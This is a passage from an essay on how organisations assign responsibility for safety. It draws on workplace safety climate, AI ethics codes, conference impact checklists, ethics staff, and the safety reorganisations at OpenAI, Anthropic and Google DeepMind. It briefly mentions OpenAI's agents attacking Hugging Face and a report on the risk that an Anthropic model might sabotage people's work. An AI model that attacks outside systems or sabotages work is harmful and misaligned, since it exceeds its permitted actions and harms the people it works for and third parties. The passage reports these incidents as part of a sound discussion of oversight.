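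There is little evidence that bonuses themselves discourage people from reporting injuries. When the GAO reviewed the research again in 2012, it found only two studies of whether bonuses tied to injury rates reduced reporting, and neither had found an effect. Experts it interviewed still thought such bonuses could reduce reporting.

There is firmer evidence that a poor safety climate reduces reporting. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical records from an insurance scheme that covered the same workers. Contractors with a good climate had left out 47% of the injuries they should have logged, and those with a poor climate had left out 81%. At those rates, if two contractors each had 100 injuries, the one with the good climate would log 53 and the one with the poor climate 19, so the second would look almost three times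 as safe. Studies that rely on official logs may therefore underestimate how much climate matters.

Even accurately reported injury figures can be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Beus and colleagues (2019) note that investigators and commentators attributed the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig partly to a poor safety climate. On the day of the explosion, which killed 11 workers, executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work. The rarity of slips and falls was little indication of the danger of a blowout.

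### From factories and hospitals to AI developers

*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop that the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held in June and July 2024. The workshop gathered experts' opinions and examples, not new experiments. In the session recorded in *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them to stop reporting accidents. An AI company that gave a bonus to teams with no safety incidents would run the same risk, and its incidents would be easier to hide than visible injuries. It would do better to reward prompt reports, even when the problem reported turns out to be harmless.

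Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons people keep quiet about safety, including steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Edmondson advised leaders to raise risks routinely themselves and to thank people for bad news as well as good. This advice fits Zohar's experiments, in which workers responded to what supervisors said every day. Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical about appointing an official critic. They cite experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent was not sincere.

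Mark Peters of Battelle, an organisation that runs laboratories for the US government, suggested adapting methods from nuclear safety. Some would transfer easily, such as a rule that staff stop when they cannot follow a test's procedure. But AI developers' procedures are only a few years old. In Michigan, doctors already knew that the five steps prevented infections, and the difficulty was getting everyone to follow them. Nobody has comparable evidence for most AI safety tests, so staff at a company with an excellent safety climate could faithfully carry out a poor test.

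Accidents are also too rare to serve as a measure. A developer that has launched 20 models without a serious accident could still face a risk of almost 14% per launch, assuming the risk is the same each time, because a company with that risk would get through 20 launches without a serious accident about one time in twenty. The developer could survey its staff about safety climate instead, but a survey measures what people perceive. A good score would not be reassuring if engineers had come to see a serious fault as normal, as NASA's booster team had before the *Challenger* accident.

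Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described research in which, as an organisation automated more tasks, fewer people had the experience to know when to step in. As agents do more of the work at AI developers, engineers may stop running safety tests themselves and lose their sense of what a strange result looks like. A developer could have engineers run some of the tests by hand every few months and compare their results with the agents'. This would show whether the agents were missing anything and keep the engineers familiar enough with the tests to question them.

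## What happened when AI researchers and companies tried

Since about 2018, people who build AI have tried both ways of assigning responsibility. Conferences and professional bodies gave individual researchers codes to follow and forms to fill in, while companies hired ethics staff and wrote internal policies. People in the field call most of this work "responsible AI". It mainly concerns unfair treatment, privacy and misuse, and seldom deals with catastrophic risks, but it is closer to AI safety than diversity committees or surgical checklists are.

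### A code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, wants people in computing to rely on its code of ethics when they face a moral choice at work. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such choices. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 experienced developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online.

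The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software like this, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation.

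The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It also compared the code with a sentence about strong ethical standards, which may itself have had some influence. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no effect. All eight studies, like this experiment, asked about imaginary decisions, with no real manager or deadline.

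The most hopeful result for individual-level measures concerned the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. A real case may influence people more than a list of principles. However, the researchers did not choose which students knew the story, and students who follow such news may already have been more careful. When the researchers' university announced the results (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. An AI company could try teaching its engineers how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, then check whether the engineers handle a late test differently.

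### Impact statements

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. They told authors to "discuss both positive and negative outcomes" but gave little further guidance, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. Of the more than 9,400 papers submitted, the organisers sent 13 to ethics advisers. The organisers rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

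Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. In about 10% of papers, authors in effect declined to give one, some writing only "Not applicable". The organisers allowed this for very theoretical work, and it happened in a quarter of the theory papers. A rough count of words suggested that authors wrote more about benefits than harms. In a survey the paper cites, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half less than one.

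The longest and most thorough statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. That is only one paper, though, and there was also more to discuss because GPT-3 had so many possible uses.

The requirement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, the 2021 programme chairs, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The chairs replaced the statement with a checklist that put "minimal burden" on authors. One question asked whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection, and any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs had extended by a page.

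The share of papers that discussed the effects of the work then fell from about 90% in 2020 to 32.9% in 2021, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. Their software searched for set phrases and could have missed some discussions, but they found none in a dozen papers it had passed over. They also read 231 of the statements closely. In 26, the authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five they had already put one into practice. Other authors blamed possible harm on malicious users or biased data, or wrote that theoretical work had no effects on society.

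Most authors therefore seem to have written statements only because the organisers required them, which supports the organisational view. But nobody required the statements to be good, so many authors wrote just a short paragraph. An AI company that requires a test but never checks its quality can expect a similar result.

Conferences still use checklists. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors that they did not need a separate section on broader impacts, but the organisers reject papers without a checklist before review. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) lists several other large AI conferences with similar requirements. The NeurIPS instructions, which *Lost in the Request* (2026) reproduces, also ask reviewers to consider the answers, but an author can satisfy them without discussing any harm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a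 paper on statistical methods, answers "no" to the question on broader impacts because it mentions a benefit but no negative effects. This may be reasonable for a statistical method.

Public checklists let readers see how carefully people fill them in. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They judged that 53% of authors had dismissed the possible risks of their work, and that 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were poor, often because they were very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, answers on the same subject contradicted each other. Some of the 53% may have been right that their work carried little risk, but readers cannot judge that from an empty explanation.

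Authors may also have a reason to answer "yes" regardless of what they did. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of more than 10,000 submissions that used an earlier checklist. The analysis found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers follow more of the checklist's practices, but some authors gave the same answer to every question.

### What authors changed after an objection

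A reviewer who flags a paper puts more pressure on its authors than a form does, because the reviewer can also influence whether the conference accepts it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this pressure changes the research at ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 papers since 2022, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later versions of 446 and compared them with the originals.

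In 217 cases the authors made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. They changed the methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing information that identified people or adding a safety evaluation. Authors often offered partial concessions during the review, while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left these out of later versions. Reviewers at the next conference usually did not know about the earlier objection.

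The 17% may overstate the influence of the flags, because some of these authors might have made the changes anyway. It may also understate it, because authors who abandoned a project over an ethical objection would not be among the 446. Some objections may have been mistaken. In the 25 cases the researchers read closely, usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Only three authors agreed to an interview, and one of them compared peer review to a coin flip.

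Part of the problem is that reviewers usually object after authors have collected their data and run most of their experiments, much as a late test reveals a danger after an AI company has finished training a model. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the main work begins. They also want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, so that new reviewers know about them. An AI company could similarly carry unresolved warnings about one model over to the launch review of the next.

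### Fairness checklists

A fairness checklist prompts developers to look for unfair treatment at each stage of building a system. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues designed one with 48 people who worked on AI. The participants said fairness work usually depended on a few committed individuals acting on their own initiative. They hoped a checklist would give those individuals some official backing, but worried that their colleagues would tick the boxes without much thought.

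At that time, few practitioners used such checklists in their daily work, according to Deng and colleagues. When Madaio and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024, they found data scientists and product managers rewriting the questions to suit their own products and building them into existing procedures. This is a good sign, because people who only want to get through a checklist rarely bother to rewrite its questions. However, people who agree to discuss a fairness checklist with researchers are probably more enthusiastic about it than most of their colleagues.

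AI ethics staff interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) did not expect a checklist to correct a problem by itself, but they thought it could alert an expert, who could then talk to the team. This suggests that a checklist needs someone with the time to respond to the answers, as the catheter checklist did in Michigan's hospitals. Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether their checklist made any system fairer, so its benefits remain unproven.

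### Ethics staff inside companies

Early interview studies found companies relying heavily on volunteers. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. When one interviewee raised the subject, colleagues responded, "Whose job is this?" Volunteers found it hard to get credit for the work in their performance reviews, and a few people described stress. Some had left their organisations by October 2020.

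Companies mostly acted in response to bad publicity or legal pressure. To persuade colleagues, some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in models about to launch. One person circulated screenshots of a system's worst results to win support. The volunteers achieved something, but a company that depends on them can't be sure anyone will check the next model.

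Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics. By the time of their study, more companies had full-time ethics staff. Most interviewees said their colleagues agreed with their aims, but they still struggled to get their recommendations adopted. Ali and colleagues identified product launches, performance metrics and reorganisations as barriers.

Launches were a barrier because product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set the deadlines. Teams often asked for ethics advice only after they had trained a model, when any large change would delay its release. One interviewee described the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams that asked early could use the advice to change the design, and there was less conflict.

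Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, which worked against ethics staff because fairness had no agreed measure. When ethics staff recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. An intern at a large technology company had to look for proof that slowing down harmful activity on its platform would cost less than allowing it, but never saw any strong enough to convince the company.

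Ethics staff had little formal authority and depended on personal relationships, which they lost whenever the company reorganised its teams. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried.

Some ethics staff succeeded through persuasion. One avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence in a team and made sure that person was in the room. Results depended on the people involved, and ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent teams. Speaking up could also be risky. One interviewee left a company after realising that anyone who found a serious problem just before a launch might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Many interviewees thought that women and members of minorities faced greater pressure of this kind.

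A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee, and they generally liked the arrangement. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2022), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners about borrowing more thorough procedures from safety engineering, including a method based on Nancy Leveson's work. The practitioners thought these could give their risk assessments a useful structure but would be hard to use at the industry's fast pace.

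### What 161 studies report

Deng and colleagues' review covers studies published up to August 2025 and shows how much companies have changed since those early interviews. In studies from 2019 to 2022, practitioners often said they ran fairness tests after a scandal or because one person insisted. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, written policies, review boards and regular testing procedures. Some of the apparent improvement may come from changes in who took part, because researchers can interview more specialists once companies have hired them. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

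The pressures that Ali and colleagues described persist. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and deadlines that leave time only for superficial checks. Start-ups find it harder than large companies to set aside staff and time. Several studies also report that leaders resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

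Three-quarters is a share of the studies, and the share of companies that neglect the work could be different. Many of the studies recruited similar people in similar places. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included participants from Asia. People interviewed about the challenges of their work will also usually report some. Only two of the studies were controlled experiments, so the review cannot show how much giving the work higher priority would improve it.

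Many interviewees also had a personal reason to favour structural explanations. Someone whose recommendations go nowhere may prefer blaming the company's priorities to admitting that the recommendations were vague or late. Ali and colleagues heard a different account from a director at a large technology company, who had never consulted its fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. That is hard to accept, because academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racially biased systems. But one director cannot represent all product managers, and a fair test would need their accounts too. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

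### What individual responsibility can claim

The same review also contains a good deal of evidence that supporters of individual responsibility can use. More than 120 of its 161 studies report that practitioners lack the expertise or training they need, and about as many report that the work gets low priority. At least 81 studies must report both, so most of this literature does not treat training and organisational support as rival explanations.

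Even with the right tools, companies make mistakes when their staff lack knowledge. In one study, practitioners deleted data on people's sex to try to stop a system from discriminating on that basis. This often fails because other information, such as job history, can reveal a person's sex. In another study, some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked the ones that made their system look fair. An AI company with a protected schedule for its biological tests could make similar mistakes if its testers did not know what a worrying answer looks like.

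Committed individuals also created some of the structures that now exist. Rakova and colleagues found that even in the organisations that dealt with problems early, individuals usually drove the work. Anyone who argues that companies should set up safety teams has to explain who will persuade them, and in these cases it was often volunteers.

The interviews also give reason not to rely on individuals. Ali and colleagues' interviewees were among the most knowledgeable and committed people in the industry, and 24 of the 25 had graduate degrees, yet many could not get a product changed once its launch was close. By contrast, one recent study that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their organisation helped them learn and use the tools. These developers had both knowledge and support, so the study cannot show which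 mattered more, but it suggests that ordinary developers will do the work when a company makes it easier.

Training also depends partly on the company, which decides whether staff get time to learn. An engineer who doesn't know how to test a model for dangerous abilities may need a course, but a manager has to pay for it and keep the engineer's other work from filling the time. The company then needs to keep the people it has trained, who may burn out or leave in frustration.

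### From fairness to severe risks

Deng and colleagues found few studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and recommend more research inside frontier developers. Most of the studies concern systems that make predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Some of the barriers may be lower for severe risks. Fairness staff often could not tell engineers what counted as a worrying result, but a frontier developer can if it sets danger thresholds in advance. Safety staff may also find it easier to get a chief executive's attention, because biological weapons sound more alarming than a difference in error rates.

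Launch pressure is probably at least as strong at frontier developers, which compete to release the most capable model. They also reorganise often, and reported changes to OpenAI's safety teams in 2026 suggest that staff working on severe risks can lose their place in the company too.

The largest difference may be what prompts a company to act. A company that learns from a newspaper that its hiring software is biased can withdraw it and compensate people, although some of the harm will already be done. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, bad publicity would come far too late. A frontier developer therefore cannot rely on the pressure that moved many of the companies in Rakova and colleagues' interviews, and has to give its staff the time and authority to act before anything goes wrong.

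## Should safety staff answer to the teams they check?

Supporters of organisational responsibility agree that somebody needs the duty, authority and resources to get safety tests done, but they disagree about whom that person should report to. Some would embed safety staff in research, where they would work beside the people who train models and report to the same managers. Others would keep them independent, with their own budget and a manager who has no launch date to meet. In the late-test example, the engineer would complain either to a research manager who also wants the model released, or to a safety manager who may not have heard that the model is late.

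### The case for embedding

Embedded staff learn about problems earlier. A tester who attends the training team's weekly meeting would hear early that the model was behind schedule and could book computers and human experts for new dates, while a reviewer outside the team may find out only on the day testing was due to start.

Safety work also takes less effort when safety staff learn about a project early. Before training starts, a safety researcher can ask colleagues to leave papers about dangerous viruses out of the training data. Once the model exists, the company mostly has to choose between adding filters, retraining and delaying the launch. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed similarly found that teams that consulted them early could still change a design.

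Making a model behave as intended is a research problem, and the people working on it need the same code, computers and unpublished results as colleagues who make the model more capable. Researchers may also take criticism more seriously from someone who could do their job. Before the *Challenger* accident, by contrast, NASA's outside safety inspectors heard only about problems that its engineers already considered serious.

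### The case for independence

A manager who decides a tester's pay and computing time can influence the tester's findings without asking for anything. If a model gets half of the hard biology questions right, the tester could truthfully describe the score as either below the danger threshold or close to it. A tester whose promotion depends on the head of research has a reason to prefer the more reassuring description, and may choose it without noticing.

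Having separate managers for research and safety also brings disagreements into the open. If the two cannot agree on whether to launch without a test result, they have to take the question to the chief executive or the board, who must decide and may later have to explain why. If one person does both jobs, that person can decide alone, and the chief executive and the board may never learn that there was a question.

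Independence also has drawbacks. A safety team that reports to the board but has no access to unfinished models can object freely, but it has little information on which to base an objection. It may also have less influence over researchers because they see it as an obstacle that appears at the end of a project.

Some invented figures show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose embedded staff notice 90% of serious problems but can get only half of those fixed when a launch is close, while independent staff notice only 50% but have the authority to get 90% of those fixed. Either group working alone would get 45% of serious problems fixed. If embedded staff passed the problems they noticed to independent staff, the company would fix 81%. That works only if embedded staff can do this without asking their own manager first.

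### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

OpenAI has moved its safety staff several times. In 2023 it created the Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks, under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It gave Madry a different job in mid-2024, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). In early 2026 it broke up its mission alignment team and sent the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team had promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity.

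In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

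Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the reasons in a staff memo obtained by Wired and quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

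These are the standard arguments for embedding, and a shorter release cycle strengthens them because a reviewer who hears about a model late has less time to catch up. But shorter cycles also make tests conflict with launch dates more often, and Chen's published remarks do not explain who would decide when Glaese's safety staff and research staff disagree. It is hard to judge how much independence the safety teams lost, because OpenAI's leaders could reject safety advice even before July.

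On 17 August news outlets relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety".

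The dispute is about whether the team still exists. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate kinds of risk, as The Next Web pointed out. It concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI could reply that one executive, Jain, has that overview. Whether one executive can replace a team depends on how much time that person has to compare the risks. A model that is only moderately good at both biology and hacking, for example, may still be dangerous to a laboratory whose equipment is online.

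OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the reorganisation. There is no public evidence that the reorganisation contributed to the attack or that the attack prompted any part of the reorganisation.

Other safety leaders left around this time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment. People leave companies for many reasons, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer also left that summer. But a safety team with new managers has fewer people who remember why earlier limits were set or who can confidently refuse a senior colleague.

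### Changes at OpenAI since August

Part of OpenAI's formal decision process sits outside its research department. According to the company's Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leaders' decisions to accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, adds that staff must write down why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. This record gives the committee specific reasoning to question.

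In September Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, as well as its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with this background can recognise a weak safety argument, which is useful when the managers presenting it also run research. But a part-time director depends on those managers for information, and Christiano asked the public to judge the company by results that outsiders can verify.

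David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. The company replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Robinson's account shows that a well-placed employee found the process too hurried, but it can't show how many launches would have gone differently if safety staff had reported to someone else.

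Later that month Madry came back to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. According to Infobae, neither of them named a formal post. Madry may have considerable influence, since Pachocki and the chief executive both asked Madry to return. If so, that influence is personal and would end if Madry left again. Supporters of organisational responsibility see this as the weakness of relying on individuals.

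In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code and monitoring systems as their work requires, and can talk to the staff responsible.

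An outside assessor who works inside the company could know what embedded staff know without depending as much on its managers. Much then depends on what the assessor may publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms Apollo announced. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

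These assessors can report a problem but cannot stop a launch. They also work for a fixed period, so a danger that appears after it ends may go unnoticed unless OpenAI renews the arrangement.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic concentrates authority in its Responsible Scaling Officer, who, with the chief executive, approves decisions to develop or release models. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan therefore helped to lead the development of the models and also checked them. This made the role more like that of OpenAI's new vice-president than the separate title suggests. A co-founder probably understands the models better than a compliance officer would and is harder to push aside, but has as much reason as anyone to want them released.

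Anthropic has added some protection against this conflict. A 2025 version of its policy let staff take complaints about the officer to members of the board. The company also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in its colleagues' safety arguments. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work, along with that team's review of the report. METR also wrote a review. The company could still fire its internal reviewers if it disliked their conclusions, but publishing their review makes it harder to ignore, because readers can compare the criticism with what the company did next.

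In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the designs of its models, which it considered too likely to leak. The same article reports that OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and removed some of the findings METR wanted to share.

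Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies more on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, one or more senior bodies would review the response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. The framework named an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council inside the laboratory, and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) According to a company article from April 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Such committees give people from outside research a formal say, but if several of them can review a plan, each may assume that another has studied the difficult part.

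Google DeepMind also separates testers from developers for some tests. Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models describes "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's development team carry out to inform release decisions. The developers receive the general findings but never see the questions, so they cannot train the model to pass. A company can separate the two groups this way even if both ultimately report to the same executive, but the separation does not protect testers from that executive when their results are unwelcome.

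### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide these jobs using a scheme called the three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors popularised in 2013. The first line is the managers who run the business, who are responsible for the risks their own work creates. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether everyone else is doing their job and report to the board.

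Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of the models they build. A risk management team would help them, set common standards and monitor the results. An internal audit team, independent of everyone in the company except the board, would test whether the system works. Schuett argued that this could reveal risks nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and give directors information that had not passed through the chief executive. His argument is theoretical, and the paper does not compare AI companies that use the scheme with companies that don't.

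In the late-test example, the head of research would be responsible for delivering the model in time for the test. The risk team would watch the dates and object if the test no longer fitted the schedule. An auditor would review a year of launches and tell the board how many had gone ahead without a test result. The head of research could not pass responsibility to the risk team, which answers the worry that specialists make everyone else careless.

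The scheme also helps with the OpenAI case, because a "safety team" often does more than one of these jobs. Staff who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are building part of the product and can reasonably report to research. Different staff, who report elsewhere, should judge whether the refusals are good enough. If Glaese's teams do both jobs, moving only the second group out of research would keep most of the benefit that Chen wanted from integration.

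Banks had three lines of defence before the financial crisis of 2008, but the scheme did not protect them. The British parliamentary commission that led to the Senior Managers Regime concluded in 2013 that the lines had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. A 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements made similar criticisms and added that specialists often lacked the skills to understand what the front-line staff were doing. An AI company could easily repeat that mistake by staffing an independent risk team with generalists.

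### NASA after *Columbia*

NASA is a rare case of an organisation that received detailed instructions, after a disaster, to make its safety experts independent. In January 2003 insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been in the unusual position of having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. It also criticised a system in which the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

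The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. This body would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. An AI company could copy most of this arrangement. A body outside the research division would decide which tests a model must pass, and the training team could not waive any of them.

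NASA created its Independent Technical Authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who gave named experts the power to approve or refuse changes in their own fields. Nancy Leveson and colleagues analysed the plan that year, partly with a computer simulation. In their model, a respected authority attracts good engineers and so keeps its influence, while one that loses credibility also loses the people who could restore it. In some simulated runs, the authority started well and later declined. These results were simulated, not observed at NASA, but they suggest that a company should judge an independent safety team by the quality of the people who want to join it.

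A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon changed the arrangement. He gave the authority to engineers at NASA's centres, whose chain of command and funding were separate from those of the projects they checked. The engineers could work closely with a project, and if they disagreed with its manager, both sides could take the dispute upwards until somebody senior settled it. This was a compromise between embedding engineers in a project and keeping them independent of it.

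The arrangement was tested publicly in June 2006, before the second flight after the accident. The chief engineer and the chief of safety both declined to approve the launch because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, since the astronauts could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight returned safely. The experts were independent but could not stop the launch. Unlike the engineers' doubts before *Challenger*, however, their objection reached the person at the top, who made the decision openly and would have been answerable had it gone wrong.

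The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, which probably did more to reduce the risk than the new reporting lines.

### Risk officers in banks

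Banks offer larger samples. Many appointed a chief risk officer in the 1990s and 2000s, and the 2008 crisis then showed which banks had taken too much risk. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Groups with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it.

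Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that during the financial crisis, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profits than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Both studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also lend cautiously, in which case results due to the board's caution would be wrongly attributed to the officer.

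Other evidence is less favourable. *The Hazards of Expert Control*, by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. After banks appointed a chief risk officer, they took on more of the new kinds of derivative that later caused heavy losses. One explanation is that traders who knew somebody else was in charge of risk felt freer to take it. Another is that the officers saw their job as making risk profitable rather than reducing it. Dobbin also worked on the diversity studies, in which naming somebody responsible generally helped, but the bank study suggests that it does not always help.

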